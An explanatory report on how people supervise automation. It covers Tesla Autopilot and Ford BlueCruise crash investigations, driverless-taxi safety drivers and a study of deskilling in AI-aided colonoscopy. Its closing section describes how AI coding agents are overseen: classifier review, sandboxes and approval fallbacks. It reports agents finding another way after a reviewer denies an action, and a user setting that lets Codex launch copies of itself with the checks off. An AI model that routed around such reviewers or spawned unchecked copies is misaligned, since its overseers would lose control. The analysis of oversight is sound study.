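Tesla's crash data also have gaps. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) explains that Tesla mostly receives data from crashes in which an airbag or a similar explosive safety device fires, and only if the car has a working antenna and a mobile signal. Airbags deployed in 18% of police-reported US crashes in 2021. Tesla's published crash rates usually count only crashes in which such a device fired, so comparing them with rates based on all police-reported crashes would make Autopilot look much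 safer than it is.

IIHS asked NHTSA to require monthly mileage figures and to keep one up-to-date record per crash, since the database contains many duplicates. The mileage figures would supply $M$, but researchers would still have to estimate $q$. Even an exact crash rate would depend on both how often the system fails and how often the driver misses the failure. A manufacturer could halve its crash rate by making the system fail half as often, even if its customers supervised no better than before.

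### The Autopilot investigation

NHTSA issued the order to find possible defects, and an incomplete list of crashes can still help with that. Investigators can examine the listed crashes and work out what each driver could have done. They did this on a large scale in EA22002, an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that closed in April 2024.

The investigators reviewed 956 crashes, the last from August 2023, in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. About half were reported under the Standing General Order. For the older half, the investigators relied on video, data recorders and logs, but for many of the newer ones they had little more than Tesla's descriptions. They set aside 489 crashes, mostly because another vehicle was at fault, there was too little data, or Autopilot was off or had nothing to do with the crash. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the other 467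 into three groups.

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 |
| The Tesla lost its grip, for example on a wet road, and left its lane | 145 |
| The driver apparently cancelled the steering assistance without meaning to, and the car left its lane | 111 |

The frontal crashes killed 14 people. For 109 of the crashes, investigators could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver before impact. It would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, including 19 with ten seconds or more, and for less than two seconds in only eight.

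A driver who can see a hazard five seconds ahead can usually stop before hitting it. A car at 70 mph covers about 510 feet in that time, and a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 0.7 g stops in about 390 feet. But in 135 crashes for which the investigators knew what the driver did, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and 78% steered that late or not at all. In March 2023, for instance, a Tesla at highway speed in North Carolina hit a child getting off a school bus. NHTSA judged that an attentive driver would have seen both the bus and the child.

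The 82% is a share of crashes, so it doesn't show how often drivers miss failures. Suppose drivers face 10,000 failures and miss 100 of them, or 1%, and 82 of those 100 brake late. If they had faced only 1,000 failures and missed the same 100, the miss rate would be 10%, but the crash records would be the same. Drivers who brake early also tend to avoid crashing, so late braking is probably common in crashes without automation too. The investigation had no matching set of crashes in which people drove Teslas by hand, so it can't show how much of the 82% to attribute to Autopilot.

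The hazard times are more informative because they show that many of these drivers had a fair chance to act, but they do not show why the drivers failed to. A log of the brakes and steering would look much the same whether the driver was looking at a phone or watching the hazard approach and expecting the car to brake. Victor's test-track experiment showed that the second kind of failure does occur. NHTSA described the Autopilot drivers as disengaged, a term that covers both kinds of failure.

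NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an outlier. Drivers could switch Autopilot on easily and use it widely, but its checks on their attention were weak. The drivers who crashed had met Tesla's requirements for engagement. NHTSA concluded that the mismatch between wide use and weak checks had created a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. Tesla recalled about two million cars shortly before the investigation closed.

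Two systems at the same level can therefore place quite different demands on a supervisor. In an IIHS survey that NTSB cited, the share of owners who were comfortable treating their Level 2 car as fully self-driving also varied, from 12% for one manufacturer to 52% for another. Some of that gap may come from differences between the manufacturers' customers, but the results of comparing Level 1 with Level 2 are likely to depend on which manufacturer's Level 2 system researchers choose.

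### When the steering stops and the speed does not

The 111 crashes in the last row of the table happened because Autopilot's two functions switch off separately. If the driver turned the wheel with enough force, the lane centering switched off but the adaptive cruise control stayed on, so the car held its speed while nobody steered.

This leaves very little time. A car six feet wide in the middle of a 12-foot lane has three feet to spare on each side. If it is traveling at 65 mph and points one degree away from the direction of the road, it moves sideways about 1.7 feet per second and crosses the line in less than two seconds. In 43 of the 55 such crashes that the investigators studied in detail, the car crashed less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering.

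These crashes look like cases of mode confusion. A driver who nudges the wheel to move away from a truck could easily assume that the car will keep steering afterwards. Other manufacturers' systems that NHTSA tested paused lane centering while the driver steered, then resumed it automatically. Autopilot instead resisted the driver's steering, so a correction took more force, and the correction ended the assistance. NHTSA argued that this design could discourage drivers from taking part in the steering.

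The logs record the force on the wheel and the change of mode, but not what the driver believed, so "inadvertent" is the investigators' interpretation. It is plausible, since few people would knowingly leave a car unsteered at highway speed. The logs also don't show whether earlier steps in automation contributed. A driver who had used cruise control alone for years would be used to steering while the car held its speed, which might help. But that driver might also notice the change later than a newcomer would, because the car would be behaving like their old one.

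### San Antonio: five seconds of glances

The fullest account of individual drivers comes from the NTSB's investigation of two fatal crashes in early 2024. Both involved a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system, in its hands-free mode. This mode works only on certain mapped highways, and a camera on the steering column checks where the driver is looking.

On the night of 24 February, one of these cars was travelling at about 75 mph on a highway in San Antonio, Texas, when it hit a Honda stopped in the middle lane. The Honda's driver died. He had a very high blood alcohol level, but the NTSB could not establish why he had stopped. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda would have been in view for about 12 seconds. Another driver had approached it shortly before and changed lanes in time.

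The Ford did not brake, and its adaptive cruise control would not have braked even if its sensors had detected the Honda. Ford designed the cruise control so that above 65 mph it ignores vehicles its sensors have never detected moving, because signs and bridges can look like stopped cars and sudden braking for a bridge is dangerous. Ford also did not expect the separate automatic emergency braking system to recognise a stopped car at that speed in the dark. Drivers were therefore almost entirely responsible for responding to stopped cars on fast roads at night, and the owner's manual did not explicitly state the 65 mph limit.

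The driver was following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. In the last five seconds, he looked at the screen for 1.4 seconds, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.6, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.0 and the road for 0.2. His glances at the road add up to one second, although another passage in the NTSB report gives the total as 0.4 seconds. Throughout, the monitor classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence.

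The monitor gave a warning once the driver had looked away from the road for five seconds without a break. The timer reset whenever the camera detected a look ahead, even one of 0.2 seconds. A driver could therefore look at the screen for 4.8 seconds and the road for 0.2, over and over, without getting a warning. That driver would be looking away 96% of the time, and at 75 mph the car would travel more than 500 feet between glimpses of the road.

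Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, has a stricter rule for its top ratings. The monitor must also warn drivers who look away for a total of ten seconds within any 30, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The driver in the example above would get a warning after about ten seconds.

The earlier calculation, in which frequent short lapses could be safer than rare long ones, assumed that drivers who look up see what is in front of them. None of the San Antonio driver's last looks at the screen lasted more than 1.6 seconds. But if his looks at the road were too brief for him to recognise a stopped car, his lapse in effect lasted the whole five seconds.

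How much people see in a glimpse depends partly on what they expect. In laboratory studies cited by the NTSB, people watched very short clips of driving scenes. When half of the clips contained a hazard, people usually spotted it in less than half a second of video. When only 1% of the clips contained one, they missed sudden, obvious hazards in 57% of trials. Someone supervising a reliable car on a quiet highway is much closer to the second situation, so a monitor that accepts very short looks at the road is most likely to overestimate what the driver has seen when hazards are rarest.

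NTSB attributed the crash to distraction caused by overreliance on the automation. The distraction is well documented, but the overreliance is an inference, since people also look at navigation screens when they drive by hand. The best evidence for overreliance is that the driver looked away again after each of two warnings from the monitor. The warnings came 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, each after he had looked away for at least five seconds. He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road.

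NTSB estimated that he looked away for a total of 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. That seems slightly too high, because most of the look away that set off the first warning came before those 30 seconds began. His recorded time looking away within that period adds up to roughly 10 to 13 seconds, although he may also have looked away at moments for which no data survive.

### Philadelphia: eyes forward, phone in the way

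Eight days later, in the early hours of 3 March, another Mach-E on BlueCruise drove through roadworks in Philadelphia at 72 mph, where the limit was 45. It hit a car whose driver had stopped behind a broken-down vehicle, apparently to help. The drivers of both stopped vehicles died.

This time the monitor recorded the Ford driver as looking at the road throughout the last five seconds, with high confidence. But a still image from the same camera, taken two seconds before impact, showed her hand around a dark object that looked like a phone, about level with the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put a test driver in the same position in another Mach-E and had him look at a phone held there. The monitor consistently classified him as looking through the windshield. The camera faces the driver from the steering column, so it cannot capture an object between the top of the wheel and the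 road.

Automation was only one of several causes. NTSB estimated the driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes a driver is impaired, and a blood test also found cannabis. Because she was speeding, the stopped car was in view for five seconds instead of about eight. Another car ahead of her had just swerved around it, which may have left her even less time. People crash in these circumstances without automation, so this case is much weaker evidence than the San Antonio crash that partial automation erodes supervision. It does show that the car allowed hands-free driving through roadworks at 27 mph above the limit.

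The two monitors' classifications also matter for studies of supervision that use data from cars. If Ford had used the monitor's classification in the last five seconds to search its records for inattentive drivers, it would have found neither of these two. An older and even cruder method infers attention from force on the steering wheel. In a fatal Autopilot crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, the car had detected such force for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on.

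### What NTSB recommended

The NTSB issued six new recommendations. It asked NHTSA to require driver monitors that add up short looks away from the road and can distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it. It also recommended that cars with partial automation notify their manufacturer of any reportable crash and record whether the system was on and what warnings the driver received. It asked the Department of Transportation for design guidelines for all manufacturers, including top speeds that match what each system can handle.

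The recommendations to Ford were to improve its monitor in the same way, to keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is on, and to restrict speeding. Drivers could switch off the emergency braking while using BlueCruise, although neither of these two drivers had.

NTSB has sought better crash data from cars with automation since 2017. NHTSA planned a step toward a rule on such data but withdrew the plan in 2025. The European Union has required new models to record the state of their safety systems since 2022. NTSB and the police needed Ford's help to extract and decrypt the data even to establish that BlueCruise was on in each crash.

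### Cars with and without partial automation

Investigators choose crashes because something went wrong, so their cases cannot show whether partial automation makes crashes more or less frequent. Comparing similar cars with and without it is a better way to find out. Crashes probably become known in much the same way for both groups, which removes the most serious part of the reporting problem.

IIHS, which US car insurers fund, published such a comparison in 2024. According to NTSB, the study covered Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017. It compared cars with partial automation to the same or similar models with only crash-avoidance features, such as automatic emergency braking. After the researchers adjusted for other differences, such as headlight quality, the cars with partial automation did not crash less often. IIHS concluded that partial automation is more a convenience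 feature than a safety feature.

This is the best evidence here on what partial automation does to crashes overall, but it could easily miss a sizeable effect. The study compared cars that had the system, but their owners may seldom have switched it on. If they used it for 10% of their miles, doubling the crash rate while it was on would raise the cars' overall rate by only 10%, and halving it would lower the overall rate by 5%. Differences of that size are hard to detect among all the other reasons people crash. The cars are also old, and newer systems steer in many more situations.

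If partial automation really has no net effect, driver inattention may be offsetting its benefits, as in the earlier model of effort and risk, or it may have little effect in either direction. We cannot tell from the comparison which explanation is right.

### Full Self-Driving and the record since 2025

Attention has since shifted from Autopilot to Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (FSD). FSD follows a route, changes lanes and parks, but a driver must still supervise it, so it is a Level 2 system despite its name. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into FSD on 2.88 million Teslas. According to the Chinese news agency Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2025), the agency had received 58 reports of the system breaking traffic laws, for example by running red lights or driving against traffic. These included 14 crashes, which injured 23 people. A year earlier, NHTSA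 had opened a similar investigation after four crashes in poor visibility.

Most of the 58 reports evidently involved no crash, which makes them unusual in this field. Some may describe failures that the driver caught, which are needed to calculate a miss rate but are missing from crash records. But people choose whether to complain, and a driver who calmly brakes when the car is about to run a red light has little reason to write to a regulator. Dividing 14 by 58 would therefore greatly overstate how often failures lead to crashes.

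In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson identified three more fatal crashes in federal records (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, 2026) and asked how much the public could learn from such heavily redacted records. Manufacturers can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for, and the written account of the crash. IIHS asked NHTSA to stop companies from redacting entire accounts.

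The first description of a crash can be misleading. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house near Houston, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told sheriff's deputies that he had been using automated driving assistance (TechSpot, *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home*, 2026). Less than a month later, the NTSB found in its preliminary report that he had overridden FSD by pressing the accelerator all the way down, and that the car had reached more than 70 mph (ABC13 Houston, *Tesla driver manually overrode FSD, reached speeds of more than 70 mph*, 2026). This matched the local police's findings, according to McClenagan's *Preliminary NTSB findings* (2026).

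If FSD was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the impact, this crash belongs in the Standing General Order data alongside crashes in which the driver did nothing. But here the driver intervened and the intervention was the problem, which is nearly the opposite of missing a failure by the system. Pedal data show that he pressed the accelerator, but not whether he meant to or what he thought the car was doing. It would have been wrong to count this crash as evidence of inattentive supervision based on the first reports.

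### Level, time and path in the crash record

The Standing General Order does not cover Level 1, so a crash with adaptive cruise control alone goes unreported unless lane centering was also on within the previous 30 seconds. The data therefore cannot show how the level of automation affects crashes, because there is no lower level to compare with Level 2. The IIHS study comes closest to such a comparison, and it found no clear difference in crashes. EA22002 and the San Antonio investigation establish the narrower point that some drivers using Level 2 stop supervising for long enough to cause fatal crashes.

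Crash investigations contain slightly more evidence about how long drivers had used the system. The San Antonio driver had bought his car new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles, so NTSB ruled out inexperience as a cause. NTSB also stated that unfamiliarity with the system had played no part in either crash or in the partial automation crashes it had investigated earlier. The evidence does not support that statement for the Philadelphia crash, because NTSB could not determine how much experience the driver had.

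Even if every driver had been experienced, this would not show that experience makes people careless. If people kept a car for five years and their risk of crashing never changed, about 98% of crashes would still happen after the first month, because that month is only one-sixtieth of the time. Researchers would need to know how many hours drivers had used the system before they crashed, and the same figure for drivers who did not crash.

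A crash report gives the car's make, model and year, but nothing about the driver's earlier experience with automation, such as what they owned before or whether they had used earlier versions of the same software. Manufacturers can also keep the current software version confidential, although it is the only item in the report that would show which step of a rollout the car had reached.

NTSB's recommendations would not change this, because the data it wants cars to record cover the system and its warnings around the time of a crash, not the driver's history. It would help to also know how many hours the driver had used the system, when the last major update arrived, and whether the driver had used the previous version. Manufacturers with connected cars probably have much of this data already. They would have to release the same figures for their whole fleet, because crash rates for drivers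 who were introduced to automation in steps can't be calculated without knowing how many such drivers there are and how far they drove.

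## Automation introduced in one step: driverless taxis and AI-assisted colonoscopy

Crash records do not show whether drivers came to partial automation gradually or in one step, so evidence on whether this matters has to come from cases where people skipped the early stages. More than a decade ago, Google had some of its employees skip them. The result helped persuade the company to build cars that need no human supervisor.

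### Google's freeway trial

By the fall of 2012, Google's software could drive a car in a single freeway lane, and the company wanted people outside the project to try it. *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), published by the Google project later named Waymo, describes the trial. Employees volunteered to use a Lexus for their commute. They drove onto the freeway themselves, then switched the system on. They had promised in writing to pay attention all the time, and they knew a camera was filming them.

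Over the following weeks, the volunteers told Google that their commutes had become less tiring. But Google also saw that they were not watching the road as they had promised. One turned around at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop he could use to charge his phone.

Waymo first showed the videos publicly in 2017. *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (Dave, 2017) reports that test users had napped, put on makeup and handled their phones at up to 56 mph. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said that such drivers find it hard to take over "because they have lost contextual awareness". He also said that a couple of days after the nap, the company decided to work only on cars that need no human intervention.

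Google's own account omits the nap and dates the start of the trial to 2012, while Reuters dates the filmed tests to 2013. None of the accounts gives the number of volunteers or the share who stopped watching. Krafcik joined the company only in 2015, and by the time he told the story, Waymo had a commercial reason to stress the dangers of driver assistance, which its rivals were selling. Google also wanted to serve people who cannot drive, so the trial was not its only reason for the decision.

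Still, the trial is one of the few cases in which people received an advanced highway system in one step. Some volunteers may have used adaptive cruise control before, but Google did not give them weaker systems first. At least some of them stopped watching within weeks, so supervision can fail quickly even without a gradual introduction. The trial had no comparison group that started with a simpler system, so it cannot show whether introducing automation in stages would have made the problem better or worse.

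In a speech quoted in Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Asked People To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech*, Krafcik said that the better a driver assistance system is, the more likely people are to trust it too much. If he is right, a company can't solve this problem by changing the order in which it introduces functions.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to other cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

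| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The first row corresponds to about 3 crashes. Human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and it counts injuries to anyone involved, including pedestrians and people in other cars. It does not yet report fatal crashes separately, because its cars have not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison.

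The human figures come from police reports and state mileage data for passenger vehicles, excluding freeways. Waymo weights them toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, it also adjusts for the estimated 32% that people never report to the police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be lower, at about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes. The comparison doesn't adjust for the time of day.

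Waymo's own researchers produced these figures, using methods they had published in peer-reviewed journals. The company publishes its mileage and a list of its crashes, which lets outsiders check the work. A separate analysis, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS researchers removed duplicate records and counted only the crashes they judged an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer of these crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

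IIHS found that Waymo's cars had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin they had 4% more, though the sample was small. Waymo's own page reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. Both San Francisco figures can be right because IIHS also counted crashes that only damaged property, and its data stopped at 2024. The advantage is probably largest for crashes that injure people.

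### The supervisors behind a driverless taxi

Waymo's passengers went from ordinary taxis to driverless ones in a single step, but the company made the change gradually. It took about ten years to cover its first 10 million autonomous miles and about one more year to cover the next 10 million. Waymo stated in an application to operate driverless cars that they travel only in areas where it has already tested extensively, and that it keeps a separate fleet with test drivers. Of the 89 Waymo crashes that IIHS considered serious enough to report to the police, 25 happened while someone was supervising the car.

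These test drivers, also called safety drivers, can stop watching just as car owners do. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road at night. The NTSB found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, and criticised Uber for doing too little to keep its safety drivers attentive. The driver was paid mainly to watch the car, so making supervision someone's job does not guarantee that they will do it. But one crash can't show whether professionals lapse less often than car owners.

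NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, a summary of the agency's findings, warns that complacency can lead safety drivers to become distracted and stop monitoring. In 2019, the agency asked Arizona to require developers to submit a plan for dealing with inattentive operators before the state allows them to test. It also asked NHTSA to require safety reports from developers and to check whether their plans include adequate monitoring of operators. In April 2026, NTSB still listed all these recommendations as open and rated NHTSA's response unacceptable.

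NHTSA has studied crashes with and without a safety driver. In *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, Wiacek (2026) reviewed 1,493 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025 in which an automated driving system had been on within the previous 30 seconds. When the system was still on at impact, the automated car was stationary in about 60% of cases. The table combines the agency's figures for rear-end crashes and same-direction sideswipes.

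| Who was driving at impact | Crashes | Automated car hit the other vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| System, with no safety driver | 504 | 14 (3%) |
| System, with a safety driver watching | 186 | 1 (0.5%) |
| Safety driver, after deliberately taking over | 45 | 14 (31%) |

Safety drivers usually take over because something is already going wrong, and when they succeed there is no crash to report, so the last row doesn't show that taking over is dangerous. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation* (Espeland, 2026) quotes a report in which another car was backing toward an automated one in a parking lot. The operator took over and reversed, but the other car kept coming and hit the front of the automated car. This counts as a crash that followed a takeover, although the operator reacted sensibly.

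The difference between the first two rows, 3% against 0.5%, might reflect collisions that safety drivers prevented, but companies may also have tested with safety drivers on different streets. Driverless cars accounted for 5% of the crashes in 2021 and 89% in the first half of 2025. Espeland attributed the growing number of driverless crashes to the increasing distance these cars travel, and explicitly made no claims about safety.

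Waymo also employs remote staff who give a car more information when it requests help with a confusing or unusual situation. Unlike safety drivers, they don't have to notice problems unprompted, so their role resembles that of a person who approves an AI agent's actions. This arrangement avoids long stretches of uneventful watching, but it cannot catch a mistake that the car doesn't detect. Waymo credits remote assistance with helping it expand safely, and an outside auditor found that the programme follows industry practice. The staff's share of the risk is unknown without figures on how often they give wrong answers.

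### Tesla moves the monitors out of the car

Tesla has withdrawn its supervisors in stages. It opened its taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with an employee in the front passenger seat. *Elon Musk Promised Self-Driving Cars For Years* (Levin, 2026) reports that Tesla put safety drivers behind the wheel in the San Francisco Bay Area. On 22 January 2026, Tesla began giving rides in Austin with no employee in the car. Tesla's head of AI wrote that only "a few" vehicles operated this way at first, in a post quoted in Claims Journal's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026).

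A passenger's video showed monitors still following those rides in a separate car, according to The Drive's *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin Without Safety Monitors* (2026). Someone in a following car can see a mistake but presumably has less chance to correct it than someone in the front seat. By August, the Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors on board, according to Bonk's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026).

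Tesla's unsupervised mileage then grew from 380,000 miles in late July to more than a million by 3 September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). On 2 December, the company announced 10 million autonomous miles without explaining how many were supervised. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, used a crowd-sourced count to put the fleet at more than 1,300 vehicles. The fleet includes the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. Even that car apparently still has a supervised stage, since *Tesla began testing approximately two dozen Cybercab robotaxis on public roads* (The Machine Record) describes Cybercabs in Detroit with temporary steering wheels and human test drivers.

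A million miles is too few to show that removing the monitors was safe. Human drivers in Austin have about 0.17 serious-injury crashes per million miles, according to Waymo's benchmark. A fleet with the same crash rate would have an 84% chance of driving its first million miles without a serious-injury crash, and an 18% chance of driving 10 million miles without one. Tesla's Austin cars had nine crashes in six months of 2025, according to Transport Topics (2026), but those crashes happened before Tesla began offering rides without a monitor in the car, and the crash rate can't be calculated without the mileage.

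Tesla's stages differ from those of a driver who buys three increasingly automated cars, because the company is deciding when a car no longer needs a human monitor, and the passengers never had a duty to watch. Interventions can fall because the car has improved or because monitors are watching less closely, so Tesla would need to check the recorded drives for mistakes the monitors missed.

### Removing the supervisor or rushing the handover

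The available data do not allow a fair comparison of safety between driverless taxis and partly automated cars. One reason is that crash rates vary widely by city. In Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Suppose a partly automated fleet in Phoenix had 2 injury crashes per million miles and a driverless fleet in San Francisco had 3. The driverless fleet would have the higher rate, even though its rate would be 55% lower than that of human drivers in San Francisco and the partly automated fleet's would be slightly higher than that of human drivers in Phoenix.

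The two kinds of car also drive mostly on different roads. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, where its cars have driven relatively little, while hands-free systems such as BlueCruise work mainly on highways. This difference may now last longer because Waymo temporarily restricted its freeway operations in November 2026, according to AFP's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026).

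The fleets differ too. Waymo maintains its own cars and knows how far they drive, and the cars' sensors detect even minor contact. Partly automated cars belong to private owners, who choose when to switch the system on, and their mileage and crash records are much less complete. Researchers could compare the two more fairly by matching trips by city, road type and time of day, but carmakers would have to release far more data.

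Even if such a comparison favoured the taxis, it would not justify selling a hands-free system to people who have never used cruise control. The taxis remove the need for a supervising driver, whereas these buyers would still have to supervise the system, with less practice than drivers who had used simpler systems first.

Google's volunteers had the faster handover, but the company published no measurements. Measurements do exist for a case in medicine, in which experienced doctors kept their jobs and received a complete AI aid all at once.

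### Colonoscopy before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen while the doctor looks. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial that switched the AI on or off by date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. This let the researchers compare unaided examinations from about three months before the introduction with those from about three months after it.

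| Examinations | Number | With at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI, unaided | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI, unaided | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI, aided | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before. If the patients were otherwise comparable, the doctors missed adenomas in about one in five patients in whom they would previously have found one. The 19 doctors averaged more than 27 years of experience, and each had done over 2,000 colonoscopies.

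Fading skill is unlikely to explain such a quick drop, because the doctors still did 47% of their examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggested that people who come to rely on an aid may be less motivated and less focused when it is off. They cited an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they used AI. A habit of waiting for the software to mark a spot could develop within weeks. It might disappear quickly if the doctor stopped using the software, whereas a lost skill would take longer to regain.

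The decline may also have nothing to do with AI. On 1 January 2022, within about five weeks of the software's arrival at all four centres, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. That freed appointments, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas for reasons that age and sex do not capture, and more than a third of the examinations had no recorded reason. The doctors may also have worked faster, but the researchers could not check this because they had no data on how long each examination took.

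The AI-aided examinations give some support to this doubt. In randomised trials, AI has raised the detection rate by about 8 percentage points on average. In Poland, however, the rate with AI was lower than the rate before AI was introduced, though that difference could be due to chance. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, the later rates would be low both with and without AI. Reliance on AI could produce the same pattern only if it had weakened the doctors' own searching by more than the software's marks made up for.

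Another objection is regression to the mean. A centre that happens to find unusually many adenomas in one three-month period will probably find fewer in the next, with or without AI. This can explain why the centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, 12.1 percentage points. But if regression to the mean were the only cause, we would also expect the centres with the lowest initial rates to improve, and detection fell in all four centres.

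The fall was also uneven among the doctors. The five women's detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Much of the overall result therefore depends on a few people. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed the same at about 0.06 per examination, so the study does not show that doctors missed more of the growths most likely to become cancer.

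There is also evidence against deskilling. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's findings "a reassuring signal" for colonoscopy with AI. Doctors might learn from the software's marks what a subtle adenoma looks like, and so get better at working without the software.

The study lacked a control group of Polish centres that did not introduce AI in those months. Such centres would have gone through the same suspension of screening, so a similar fall there would indicate that the software was not the cause. Budzyń and colleagues called for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors would work for one period with AI and one without it, in random order.

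Neither design would test whether introducing the aid gradually makes a difference, because every doctor would still receive the complete aid at once. Testing that would require another group whose software started with a smaller role and later moved on to live marks. At first it might, for instance, check each section of bowel only after the doctor had finished looking at it. If both groups then did equally badly on days without AI, gradual introduction would not have protected the doctors' unaided performance. Trainees would need a separate trial, since someone who learns colonoscopy with live marks from the first day has no earlier unaided performance that could decline.

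## Staged permissions for AI agents: usage logs, interviews and an approval experiment

For people who started using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, after mid-August 2026, an AI model reviews the agent's actions unless they change a setting. They may never get used to approving commands one at a time, much like a trainee who learns colonoscopy with the software's marks switched on. Earlier users moved to this setting in steps, and Anthropic has published data on what they did as they moved.

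### From approving every command to approving almost none

Claude Code used to ask its user before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering account of the system that later replaced them. Users who tired of the prompts could write rules that let certain commands run without approval, or turn the prompts off altogether by starting the agent with the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` flag.

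By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). 5% of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed every command that starts with a program such as "python", which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger. If all three percentages refer to the same group of users, about 97% of the people who wrote a rule let the agent do almost anything.

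A rule like this could easily widen an agent's permissions without the user noticing how much. The user sees one more familiar name on a list of permitted commands and gets fewer prompts. However, the account of unnoticed changes was based on many small steps, whereas this rule makes one very large change that looks small.

Under automated review, which Anthropic calls auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those in the project folder without a check, since the user can review and reverse the edits later. A second model, the classifier, judges nearly everything else, including shell commands and web requests. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries to find a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session,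 Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Automated review also suspends the broadest standing rules and sends the commands they covered to the classifier. Someone with a rule for Python commands therefore faced more checking after moving to automated review, even though it is a higher step on the permission ladder.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made automated review the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. A later version makes it the default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps.

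### Codex and its sandbox

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, now works by default inside a sandbox, where it can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands without asking. It needs approval only for actions that reach outside the sandbox, such as connecting to the internet. In April 2026, OpenAI added a setting in which a separate agent decides on those requests. The setting changes who reviews a request but does not enlarge the sandbox, according to OpenAI's documentation.

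Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrated the effect with 10,000 actions from inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 would have needed a person's approval. The reviewing agent approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found another way after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so the user would have seen three prompts instead of 720.

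Some people apparently found even 720 prompts in 10,000 actions too many. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had let every command beginning with "python" run outside the sandbox. One person's settings always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with the checks turned off.

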